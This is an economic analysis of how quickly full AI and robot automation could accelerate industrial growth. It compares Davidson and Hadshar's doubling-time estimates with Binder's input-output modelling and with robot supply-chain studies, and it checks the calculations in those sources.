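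Ordinary supervision probably explains little of the gap. At the technology firm in Hoffman and Stanton's survey, a worker one standard deviation better than average produced 13 per cent more than the average worker. A manager one standard deviation better than average added about three times as much across the whole team, or about 0.4 of one person's output. In a team of ten, that is a gain of 4 per cent. A threefold gain would have to come mostly from better products, schedules and factory layouts.

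### How many people could switch to manual work

A country where fewer than half of workers do manual jobs could double its manual workforce if enough office workers switched. The world as a whole probably couldn't, because manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers globally, as one commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's forum post pointed out. If, for illustration, 70 per cent of workers were manual, the manual workforce would grow by a factor of only about 1.4 even if everyone else switched. Retired people and others without jobs could add to this, but many are unable or unwilling to do physical work.

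The commenter also expected many knowledge workers to prefer unemployment benefits or a basic income to manual labour. High wages could draw subsistence farmers into factories, with tractors replacing them in the fields. That could raise output a great deal, but it would not add to the number of manual workers, because farmers already are manual workers. Someone would also have to build the tractors and factories first. Office workers who did switch would start well below the average skill level, which makes it harder to double the workforce and its productivity at the same time.

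### What happens when the machines stay the same

Multiplying the three factors assumes that four times as much labour produces four times as much output. In a workshop with ten lathes and ten operators, thirty more operators would spend most of their time waiting for a lathe.

Economists often describe this with a Cobb-Douglas production function, here Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6. Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is effective labour, and A is how efficiently the firm uses capital and labour. The exponent 0.6 is labour's share of income and means that 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent.

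Doubling both the number of workers and their productivity makes L four times as large. If K stays fixed, output rises by a factor of 4^0.6, or 2.3. Tripling A as well raises output 6.9 times in total, while increasing A by 17 per cent raises it only 2.7 times. The last row of the table uses smaller gains in labour too. Workers become 1.3 times as productive, roughly what it would take to bring everyone up to today's 90th percentile, and the workforce grows 1.4 times, as in the example above.

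| Assumptions | Effective labour | Output from labour alone | Gain from better firms | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple multiplication | 4 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Capital fixed | 4 | 2.3 | 3 | 6.9 |
| Capital fixed, Binder's closeable gap | 4 | 2.3 | 1.17 | 2.7 |
| The same, with smaller gains in labour | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.17 | 1.7 |

The formula may overstate the gain because it assumes firms can replace machines with people fairly easily. If substitution were half as easy (an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 1), four times the labour would give only 1.8 times the output. If each job needed a fixed set of machines and all the machines were already in constant use, extra labour would not raise output.

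On the other hand, many machines stand idle at night. A factory that runs one shift could put its new workers on a second and make nearly twice as much with the same equipment, provided it could get the materials and power. Firms would also invest during the boom, but the capital stock would have to grow very quickly for output to rise tenfold. Adding 50 per cent more capital would raise output by only about 18 per cent, taking the gain from 2.7-fold to 3.2-fold.

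Davidson and Hadshar use a similar argument when they estimate how fast robots could multiply. Better workers and better firms together should make production six times as fast. But they call that aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly, so they use a factor of two to four instead. They don't make the same reduction for the first stage, where it would lower the total from 12 to between 4 and 8.

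If output rose tenfold in three years, it would double every 11 months on average. That is slightly faster than the annual doubling Davidson and Hadshar expect from the first robot factories, but the growth would then stop. A rise of 2.7 times over the same period would mean a doubling about every 25 months. A rise of 1.7 times, the figure in the table's last row, would still mean growth of about 19 per cent a year over those three years, several times today's rate.

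## How fast robot factories could copy themselves

Growth would start to compound in the robot stage. Davidson and Hadshar expect an initial doubling time of about a year, even with today's physical technology. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

### What has to double

To copy itself, a set of robot factories also needs mines, power plants and construction equipment. Together they form a self-replicating industrial base, which can make all its own parts from raw materials and energy. For example, the plant that makes the bearing in a robot's elbow needs steel and grinding machines. The firms that make grinding machines need castings, motors and chips, and the steelworks needs bearings for its rollers. If the plants in the set can make everything the others need, the set can grow without buying anything from outside. But if only human-run firms can make one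 of the inputs, perhaps the light-sensitive chemicals for printing chips, the whole set can eventually grow no faster than those firms do.

Much of today's economy isn't involved in making robot factories. Binder points out that the growth rate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters, because those workers don't make machines.

In the fastest-growing mix of industries in Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), robots make up only 1.4 per cent of output and data centres 0.5 per cent, compared with 19.5 per cent for construction and 17.1 per cent for machinery. Many of the robots would be arms on factory floors, or self-driving excavators and cranes. Binder bases his cost estimates on humanoids because a machine with a human's physical abilities could certainly do a human's job, although a self-driving van would be better for deliveries than a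 humanoid driver.

### How soon a factory pays for itself

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. The one they trust more compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce. In 2022, American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added $2.6 trillion of value, which is what they sold minus what they paid for materials, energy and services. If all of the value added each year took the form of new buildings and equipment, it would equal the existing stock after 5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years.

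Davidson and Hadshar print both amounts in billions, but they must mean trillions. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts all privately owned plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion, and manufacturing's share can't be only one five-thousandth of that. The error doesn't affect the ratio. Their summary table also inverts the ratio, which would give about half a year, but the text calculates it the right way round.

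Capital doubles in less than this payback time if each new machine helps to make the rest as soon as it is finished, rather than sitting idle until a complete second set is ready. Capital then grows at a continuous rate of 2.6 / 5.4 = 0.48 a year and doubles in 0.693 / 0.48 = 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the growth rate would fall to 0.38 and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years.

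Davidson and Hadshar get from two years to one without mentioning compounding. They first consider two reasons why two years might be too short. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, though Davidson and Hadshar consider this a small factor because ambitious firms have been faster. Their estimate also treats all value added as available for new factories, but labour is currently very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. They expect robots to cost less than people and think running factories day and night would more than cover the remaining labour cost. They then apply their two- to fourfold speed-up from AI control, which brings the estimate down to a year or less.

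That last step is the weakest. If better management added only the 12 per cent that Binder allows for a typical manufacturing industry, the payback time would still be about 1.9 years. But compounding makes the doubling time a third shorter than the payback time, so the one-year figure is more plausible than this weak step makes it seem.

A bigger problem is that the estimate covers only manufacturing. Manufacturers buy ore, electricity and freight from other industries, so mines, power stations and railways would have to double too, and their capital isn't part of the $5.4 trillion. Not every dollar of value added can become a dollar of new factory either, because some of it comes from plants that make goods like shampoo and breakfast cereal and can't switch to making lathes.

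### How soon a robot pays for itself

Davidson and Hadshar's other method starts from a deliberately unrealistic scenario. Humanoid robots drop from the sky, able to do any physical task as well as a person. They cost the same as today's robots, and AI directs them as well as the most productive workers. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as much, and Davidson and Hadshar double that again because it matches the best workers. Its work is therefore worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in 100 / 240 of a year, or five months. Actual prices range from $30,000 to $150,000, which would give anything from six weeks to seven and a half months. (Their table has this ratio upside down too.)

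Davidson and Hadshar consider a doubling time of five months too short, mainly because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If the manufacturer spreads that cost over ten years of production, the price of each year's robots covers a tenth of it. But if the number of robots has to double in a year, the price of that year's robots must cover a whole new factory, so the factory cost per robot is ten times as high. With a doubling time of two years, it is five times as high. Davidson and Hadshar think two years is feasible because a robot would earn "6X" as much in two years as in five months. The correct figure is 24 / 5 = 4.8, slightly less than the fivefold rise in factory costs.

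Even so, two years is probably too long, because it would be right only if factory costs made up a robot's entire price. Suppose they make up a fifth of it. With a doubling time of T years, each robot costs $80,000 + $20,000 × 10 / T and earns $240,000 × T before the next doubling. Cost and earnings are equal when T is about 1.1 years.

Building quickly also costs more. New factories usually take one to two years to build, and Davidson and Hadshar calculate that a five-month doubling would require a 50-fold speed-up, which would mean finishing a two-year project in two weeks. That seems stricter than necessary, since building the factory in two months would leave three months for making robots, although even that would be very fast. Taking both costs into account, they lengthen the estimate to one to two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less by assuming, without giving a source,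 that half the cost of building a robot is human cognitive labour that AI could replace.

The method also values a robot's work at a human wage. The first robots might earn that much by filling jobs on existing machines, but later ones would have fewer machines to work with. A robot's payback time can also be much shorter than the economy's doubling time. Binder assumes a mass-produced robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour, every hour of the year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. His automated economy still takes about a year to double, because robots need buildings, machine tools and steelworks, which take much longer to pay for themselves.

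Both methods give a doubling time of a year or less, which makes the "few years" in the appendix's last line hard to explain. Davidson and Hadshar list reasons to expect a time at the short end of their range, including help from human workers and the use of existing factories. Their only support for a longer time is that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, but people built those. Davidson and Hadshar's later calculations use one year. Over six years, a stock that doubles annually grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every three years grows fourfold.

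### The von Neumann growth rate

To include the whole supply chain, Binder uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Binder reports that Leontief used them in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

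Imagine an economy with only two industries, steel mills and machine shops, which both use the same kind of machine. A machine in a mill produces 20 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a shop builds one new machine a year, using 10 tonnes of steel. The economy has 90 machines to divide between the two industries.

| Machines in mills | Machines in shops | Steel made per year | New machines per year | What limits growth |
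|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 72 | 360 tonnes | 36 | Too little steel |
| 30 | 60 | 600 tonnes | 60 | Nothing is in short supply |
| 45 | 45 | 900 tonnes | 45 | Too few shops |

The best split is one machine in a mill for every two in a shop. The stock then grows at 60 / 90 = 0.67 a year, provided that new machines are split the same way. This is the economy's von Neumann growth rate, and it gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.67, or just over a year. Building one machine a year takes one machine in a shop and half the capacity of another in a mill to make the steel, which also gives a rate of 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, 9 of the 60 new ones would be replacements, and the rate would fall to 0.57.

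With hundreds of industries, the same reasoning gives a matrix equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists how much each industry produces in a year. A shows what each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel that goes into a machine. B shows the capital it needs per dollar of yearly output, such as the machines in a mill. D shows what it needs each year to replace worn-out capital. All output therefore goes into making other goods, replacing old capital or adding new capital, with nothing left for people to consume. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation.

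### What the American data show

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this equation to 398 American industries. The input-output tables date from 2017, the most recent year with this much detail. Binder takes the capital stocks and rates of wear from official accounts, and adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power plants that private industry depends on.

Binder then replaces all human labour with robots and computing. Each $30,000 robot does the work of about four full-time employees. For the AI, he uses Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain, though the plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand. On the central estimate, a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. At $70,000 a year per worker, the server would pay for itself in about two and a half weeks,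 not the one week he states.

The results depend heavily on how much of the time factories run.

| How factories run | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Doubling time if robots and computing cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do today | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| At full capacity during today's shifts | 0.72 | 0.97 years | 1.7 years |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | 0.79 | 0.88 years | 1.5 years |
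| Every hour of the week, without stopping | 1.26 | 0.55 years | 1.0 years |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. Robots could change tools and repair equipment faster than people, but equipment would still need to cool and cutting tools would still wear out.

Whether a humanoid robot costs $20,000 or $50,000 has little effect on the doubling time, provided that it can do the work. With maintenance stops included, even free labour would raise the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85.

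The results for other rich countries are similar. Binder uses coarser data and assumes free labour and today's working hours. He finds growth rates from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54, so doubling times are about one to two years. He excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom because he attributes their much higher rates to faults in the data.

The American capital data cover only about 70 broad groups, so Binder gives each of the 398 industries the same ratio of capital to output as the rest of its group. Chip plants therefore get the same ratio as the rest of the electronics industry, though they probably need far more capital for the same output. Correcting this shouldn't add much to the total cost, since data centres make up such a small share of output. But how much capital an industry needs is a poor guide to how quickly it can expand, and a shortage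 of advanced chips could still delay everything that depends on them.

The factory-payback method is essentially a simplified version of this calculation, and both use official American capital accounts. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

Binder's rates also apply only to an economy that already has the best mix of industries. To reach that mix, machinery would have to rise from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of output, and metal production from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that this change would take several years.

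### Delays, depletion and consumption

Binder then makes three deductions, each in addition to the last. The table gives the growth rate per year at each step.

| After allowing for | Today's working hours | Around the clock, with maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier resources and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
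| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Final doubling time | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

As the economy grows, miners have to dig poorer ores, which takes more equipment per tonne of metal. Binder estimates that copper miners would need about a third more capital per tonne when the economy had doubled, and about 3.3 times as much when it had grown tenfold. At that point the ore would contain about 0.15 per cent copper. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, the copper is inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. However, aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and iron and aluminium are abundant. He expects poorer metal ores to reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02.

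Oil is a more serious problem. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. If the capital needed for all mining and drilling were five times as high, the growth rate with maintenance stops would fall from 0.79 to 0.50, mostly because of oil and gas.

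Replacing fossil fuels entirely has a similar effect. Using projected costs for 2030, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage wouldn't last through the night, so the solar figure is optimistic for factories that run around the clock.

The deduction for resources in the table is too small for a fully electric economy. Binder doubles the capital needed for mining and drilling, and says that this covers both poorer ores and the switch to renewable power. That gives a growth rate of 0.70, well above the 0.45 and 0.50 he gives for full electrification. Construction lags would lower those two rates to roughly 0.4, for a doubling time of about one and three-quarter years. Binder says elsewhere that, at today's costs, electrification would make the doubling time "closer to two years than one".

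Construction lags slow growth because a half-built factory ties up steel and machinery that could be producing something elsewhere. The faster the economy grows, the more it loses by waiting. Because materials arrive throughout a project, the average wait is only about half the construction time. Binder assumes an average lag of six months for buildings, which corresponds to a year of construction, and one month for equipment. This seems reasonable, since most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. In a separate test without the deduction for resources, the growth rate was still 0.46 with an average lag of two years for buildings and six months for equipment.

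**Consumption.** People would want to consume some of the output instead of reinvesting it all. Binder uses a standard formula for how much a society should save, g = (r − ρ) / θ, where g is the actual growth rate and r is the growth rate if everything is reinvested. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less people value the future than the present, including the risk that they might not live to enjoy it. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. His results correspond to a ρ of about 0.1 and a θ of about 1.5. With these values, people consume nearly half of what they could reinvest.

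The deduction for consumption is the least certain of the three because it depends on human choices. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be no workers for extra factories. Robots would supply those workers. Competition would also encourage reinvestment. If two countries started out equal and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, one that did so would produce about twice as much after two years as one that reinvested half. But consumers could also want much more than they have now. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

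### Using methods suited to cheap labour

Some of Binder's assumptions make growth too slow. He notes that American production methods were designed for human workers earning human wages, and that an automated economy could grow considerably faster with different methods. When he considers only methods in use now or in the past, his central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. If people still consumed as much as the savings formula implies, the economy would double about every seven to fourteen months.

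The simplest gain comes from no longer catering for human workers. An automated company needs no offices, canteens, payroll department or driver's cabs. Removing these gives a growth rate of 0.88, assuming firms build as fast as today's best projects and lose no time to regulation. Binder is more confident about this change than about any of the others.

Binder also considers cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts thirty years is a good investment today. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow a billion-fold over the machine's lifetime, so almost everything it produced would come too late to matter. It would be better to build something less durable and use the savings to expand sooner. How far this could go is uncertain, because Binder's upper limits for each type of equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements.

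Binder calculates that robots and computing would cost about 8 per cent of what human workers cost now. With labour that cheap, it often makes sense for firms to use more of it and less machinery. Together with the other changes and better management, this raises the growth rate to about 1.3.

Another estimate comes from older production methods. If labour were free, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017, because it used less capital per unit of output. Since 1947, firms have mostly saved labour by buying more machinery. A steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment became a worse investment than one with five workers and far more machines, but cheap robots could make the older kind of mill the better investment again.

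To estimate the gain, Binder combines production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, using a computer to choose the cheapest method for each of 97 goods that are similar enough across those years to compare. Robots and computing always come from 2017. Using only the goods that are easiest to compare, and leaving out whatever serves human workers, he gets a growth rate of 1.12. With all 97 goods and further savings from better management and cheaper equipment, he gets 1.7 to 1.8.

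The lower part of his range is easier to believe. Old plants were cheaper partly because they had less pollution control, which people living near new plants would presumably still want. The higher rates also rely on fossil fuels. A later calculation, which leaves out capital that serves only human workers, gives growth of 1.15 a year with today's energy sources but 0.48 with a grid powered by today's solar panels.

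### Possible is not the same as likely

All these estimates assume full automation. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on a forum in September 2026, wrote that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little information about how likely it is.

Binder had already accepted much of this in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. He allows that they may be right, but calls this prediction "a claim about technology rather than economics". His calculation therefore counts against the view that full automation would bring growth of only a few per cent a year, but it can't show that full automation will happen.

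Binder argues that automation needn't be complete. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, he reasons, workers could move to that task and leave the rest to machines, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. With annual doublings, that would take a little over four years, and he expects that someone would have automated the remaining task by then. This works if most people can learn the task. If it takes ten years to learn, as some toolmaking might, growth could stall much sooner.

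The same reasoning gives a very different answer if automation is gradual. If humans still did half the tasks, moving everyone to that half would only double production. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that such "weak links" will hold growth back for a long time. In their model, machines improve quickly at the tasks they can do, but the tasks that still need people increasingly limit total output. They estimate that about 2 per cent of the remaining tasks have been automated each year in the past. At that pace, half would still need people after 35 years. Growth eventually explodes in their preliminary results, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and 19 per cent higher by 2060.

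Jones nevertheless agrees with Binder about what full automation would mean. In an interview with Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), he says that growth would explode in standard models if AI and robots could do every task a human can. He expects robots to take longer than software, perhaps needing a decade of repeated redesign even with AI's help. Binder is more optimistic because he thinks robot hardware is already good enough and lacks only intelligent control. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon robots will be able to do the work, which input-output tables can't settle.

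Governments could also refuse to allow it. Binder expects regulation to slow automation but not stop it, because any country that permitted it would soon be far richer than its neighbours. That argument is strongest over the long run. In the early years, the difficulty of hiding mines, power plants and construction sites would help a government that wanted to prevent an industrial explosion.

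## From human workers to robot factories

People can only work so efficiently, even with AI directing them. Davidson and Hadshar think that if demand for physical work keeps rising after workers reach that limit, the demand could fund the development of robots that replace them altogether.

### When robots become worth building

Firms would buy a robot as soon as it did a job more cheaply than a person, even if people were still getting better at the job. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, put the price of a humanoid robot at about $100,000 and the cost of running its AI at up to $10 an hour. If the robot worked day and night for three years, and maintenance doubled the hardware cost, it would cost about $18 an hour. Binder values a worker's time at $30 an hour. Todd expects the cost of a robot to eventually fall below $1 an hour as production grows and AI gets cheaper.

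The robots on sale when Todd wrote weren't worth $18 an hour because they could do little. In Binder's view, they lacked intelligent control. Without it, engineers had to program every motion of an industrial arm in advance, so arms made sense only for jobs that repeated exactly. Paying people to operate robots remotely made sense only where nobody could be physically present. General-purpose machines become worth building once AI can control them.

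Binder also argues that AI able to do every remote job could operate a robot, because some remote jobs demand spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. If he is right, people would work under AI direction only until enough robots were built. That period could be much longer if Davidson and Hadshar are right that AI's physical skills will lag behind its ability to do office work. Either way, the ceiling on human efficiency determines when the gains from directing people run out, but not when firms start buying robots.

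McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* explains that suppliers currently won't set up production lines for humanoid parts because demand is low, and that demand stays low because the robots are expensive. The parts alone typically cost between $30,000 and $150,000 per robot, and even the low end of that range equals what Binder assumes for a finished robot. Suppliers would probably set up these lines for a robot that could do most manual jobs, because many firms would buy it at today's prices.

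### Who would do what

Davidson and Hadshar expect the handover to be gradual, with people keeping the tasks in which they have a strong comparative advantage. Comparative advantage depends on what a worker gives up by doing one task instead of another. Suppose a robot can weld twelve brackets an hour or wire three control cabinets, while a person can weld two brackets or wire two cabinets. The robot is faster at both jobs, but it gives up four brackets for every cabinet it wires, while the person gives up only one. While robots are scarce, it makes sense for robots to weld and people to wire.

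This changes when robots are plentiful. If a robot costs $3 an hour to run and wires three cabinets an hour, each cabinet costs $1 to wire, so a person who wires two an hour can't earn more than $2 an hour. People would still have a comparative advantage in wiring, but few would take the job. Davidson and Hadshar say the handover ends when robots outperform the best manual workers at every task. Human work could continue after that, until robots were also numerous and cheap enough to do all of it.

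The order in which robots take over jobs from people would also depend on what the robots make. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that early robots may specialise in making more robots, because that would be so valuable. People might keep operating older machines, which suit human bodies, while factories build new machines for robots to operate.

### Why the last tasks matter

If people have to do a share h of the work, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/h before workers run short. In Binder's example, one task in 20 still needs people, so output can grow at most 20-fold. Halving h doubles the limit, so automating half of the last tenth of the work raises it by the same factor as automating the first half of all work.

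Once the economy reaches the limit, it can keep doubling every year only if the share of work that needs people halves every year. At the past pace that Jones and Tonetti estimate, the limit would rise by only about 2 per cent a year. A machine economy that had grown 20-fold could probably raise the limit faster, because it would have far more AI working on doing so.

The limit is also lower if few people can learn the remaining tasks. If 5 per cent of the workforce already does these tasks, and only a quarter of the 95 per cent who lose their old work can learn them, about 29 per cent of the workforce can end up doing them. Output can then grow less than sixfold. The 5 per cent also has to be a share of working hours rather than of tasks, because one task in 20 could take far more than a twentieth of the hours if it is slow and awkward, as repairs often are.

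AI direction could help most here. An AI that coached a former warehouse worker through an unfamiliar repair would let more people do the last tasks. If it also doubled their output per hour, the limit would rise from 20-fold to 40-fold.

### What the human stage could supply

The first robot factories would need people to build and run them, though perhaps not very many. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. It estimates that building the plants would take about 40,000 people and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. Most of the jobs wouldn't require advanced skills, so people could train while the plants were being built.

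These numbers could be too low. Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, its 70,000-square-foot humanoid robot factory in the United States. At that density, 110 million square feet would require nearly 800,000 people, although Denain and Rivière expect larger plants to need fewer workers for their size. The estimate also leaves out workers at the mines, power stations and parts suppliers. Even so, making ten million robots a year seems possible without a large increase in the manual workforce.

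Factories are harder to reuse than workers. Like Shulman, Todd uses the weight of the world's yearly car output to estimate that converted car plants could make about a billion robots a year. He assumes half of their capacity would carry over and suggests the switch might take less than five years. He calculates that without car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 17 years if production doubled annually. However, he guesses that superintelligent AI could make such a build-up two to ten times faster than in the past.

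Counting parts gives a much lower figure. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 reducers, gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slower, stronger movement of a joint. By Denain and Rivière's count, the world makes about three million precision planetary reducers a year, and their reference design uses six of them. That is enough for at most 500,000 robots a year, if every one went into a humanoid. Converting a car plant does not relieve this shortage, which is presumably the kind Todd had in mind when he warned that a particular component might run short.

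Reducer makers could expand, however. Reducers must be precise to within micrometres, but their factories don't need clean rooms as chip plants do. Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Converting existing factories would still save time in Western countries, where a new factory usually takes at least two years to build. Refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months, about as long as building a new plant in China when cost is not a constraint.

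Davidson and Hadshar expect that using existing factories would speed up the growth in robots, but according to Binder's modelling, it would do little for the economy as a whole. He assumed that the economy could dismantle any of the roughly $50 trillion of American buildings and equipment and reuse the components. Even with no waste, this brought forward the growth in energy supply by a few months at most. Most of the useful capital was already making things that people need, and much of the rest was housing, which does not help build factories.

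### Recordings as training data

If workers wore cameras and microphones all day, AI developers could also use the recordings to train robots, which need data on physical tasks that is otherwise expensive to gather.

Binder reports that a related method, training robots on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, has produced robots that can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. These recordings can include the commands that moved the machine, so a similar machine can learn to reproduce them. Headset video of someone tightening a bolt doesn't show how hard the hand is pulling or how a two-fingered gripper should do the same job. Its value for training robots depends on how well AI can infer this missing information.

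Employers could get better data by having some workers operate robots remotely, but this requires having robots. Denain and Rivière expect capable robots to generate training data as they work. Headset recordings would therefore be most useful early on, when there are few robots to learn from, and for odd jobs that no robot has yet attempted, which are likely to be among the last that people keep.

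### Growing from a small start

A robot economy would have to start small, because robots and the machine tools to build them are both scarce. Binder uses a simple model to show how much this would delay growth. Suppose investors put a fixed share of today's output, i, into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. Let Y be today's yearly output, which stays constant, and K the robot economy's capital. That capital grows at the von Neumann growth rate, g, and investors add iY to it every year:

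dK/dt = gK + iY

If the robot economy starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (iY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the robot economy produces as much as the existing one. If each dollar of yearly output requires v dollars of capital, this happens when K reaches vY. Solving for the time gives

T = (1 / g) × ln(1 + g × v / i)

About 18 per cent of American output goes into private investment, including 13 per cent into buildings, equipment and housing. Binder treats 13 per cent of output as the most that investors could divert, because the rest of the economy makes things that a robot economy can't use. With a growth rate (g) of 0.6 a year, capital worth three times yearly output (v), roughly the American ratio, and 13 per cent of output diverted (i), g × v / i is 1.8 / 0.13, or 13.8, and the first doubling takes ln(14.8) / 0.6 = 4.5 years. If investors divert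 only 0.1 per cent of output, it takes 12.5 years. Binder's own figures are about five and twelve years.

Investing 130 times less therefore delays the first doubling by only eight years, because the robot economy needs just seven more doublings to catch up. The growth rate matters far more. If it is 0.3 a year instead of 0.6, the first doubling takes 6.9 years with the larger investment and nearly 23 with the smaller one.

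The estimate of 4.5 years is optimistic in two respects. Much of the 13 per cent currently replaces worn-out buildings and machines, so diverting all of it would leave the existing economy to decay. The model also treats every dollar of investment as equally useful, but house builders can't simply start making lathes.

### Rebuilding the economy industry by industry

Binder's main model addresses this problem by dividing the American economy into 71 industries, each with its own equipment and suppliers. An imaginary planner decides how much each industry should produce and where to build new capacity. The planner has to keep making everything people consume today, and foreign trade stays the same. All extra output goes into growth.

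According to the turnpike theorem, the planner's ultimate goal has little effect on what to build until near the end. A driver on a long journey usually does best to get on the motorway early and leave it near the end, whatever the destination. Likewise, a planner who wants as many shoes as possible in the distant future should first build the mix of industries that grows fastest, then switch to shoes at the end.

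Industries expand at very different speeds. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes so little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes longer. Utilities, which supply electricity and gas, expand the slowest of the industries that matter most for growth. They are already large, so there is less spare activity to redirect, and new power plants need a lot of capital. Since everything takes energy to make, Binder uses utilities as his best single measure of the economy's size.

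| Assumptions | Energy supply doubles after | Quadruples after | Reaches eight times today's after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's working hours | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost, today's working hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost, working around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

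The second doubling is much faster than the first because by then the economy has most of the machinery and metal industries it needs. By the third, it is growing at almost the von Neumann growth rate. Whether labour is free or costs what robots cost makes a difference of only a few months.

None of these times allows for construction delays or for people consuming more as the economy grows. In the fastest case, savings would have to pass 60 per cent of output by the second year and approach 90 per cent by the fourth, compared with about a fifth today. Binder accepts that no real economy would hold consumption down for that long, so he combines limits on saving with delays between investing in capital and being able to use it. The next table gives the years until energy supply doubles and quadruples, with equipment working around the clock.

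| Most of output that people save | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 2.4, then 3.9 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.7, then 7.9 |
| 50 per cent | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30 per cent | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then more than 10 |

With delays and savings rates he considers plausible, the first doubling takes roughly four to five years. Saving more than about 70 per cent doesn't help, because the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand any faster.

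These are closer to best cases than forecasts, at least with today's production methods, because the model's planner never builds the wrong factory and full automation is available from the first day. Binder acknowledges that investors may take time to redirect their money and that builders would have to learn automated construction. He also says the model could be too slow, because industry may have moved a long way towards automation before AI can do everything.

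A model with 71 industries could also miss a shortage of one essential product. In the comments on *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, a reader suggested that advanced chips might become the bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling. Binder was sceptical, but he said he hadn't investigated it in detail and that the problem could be hidden inside a larger industry.

The slow start gives people more time to automate the last tasks than the four years or so that annual doublings would allow. If energy supply is a good guide to output, today's economy would take about six years to grow 20-fold with equipment running around the clock, and more than nine with today's working hours, not counting construction delays.

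### Counting the robots

In the around-the-clock version, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. Robots are a small part of total capital, so they limit growth much less than energy and raw materials do.

Binder checks these numbers against Denain and Rivière's supply-chain estimate. In their scenario, demand for robots surges at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Much of 2028 goes into building new plants. They consider annual production of 1.5 to 3 million by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

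They also look at how quickly industries have responded to sudden demand. American fighter production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilisation and by a factor of 2.8 a year during it. In the cases most like robotics, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar response would allow production of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots to double every 10 to 16 months, which fits Binder's figure of about a year. For humanoids, this method gives production of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030, more than the supply chain seems likely to support.

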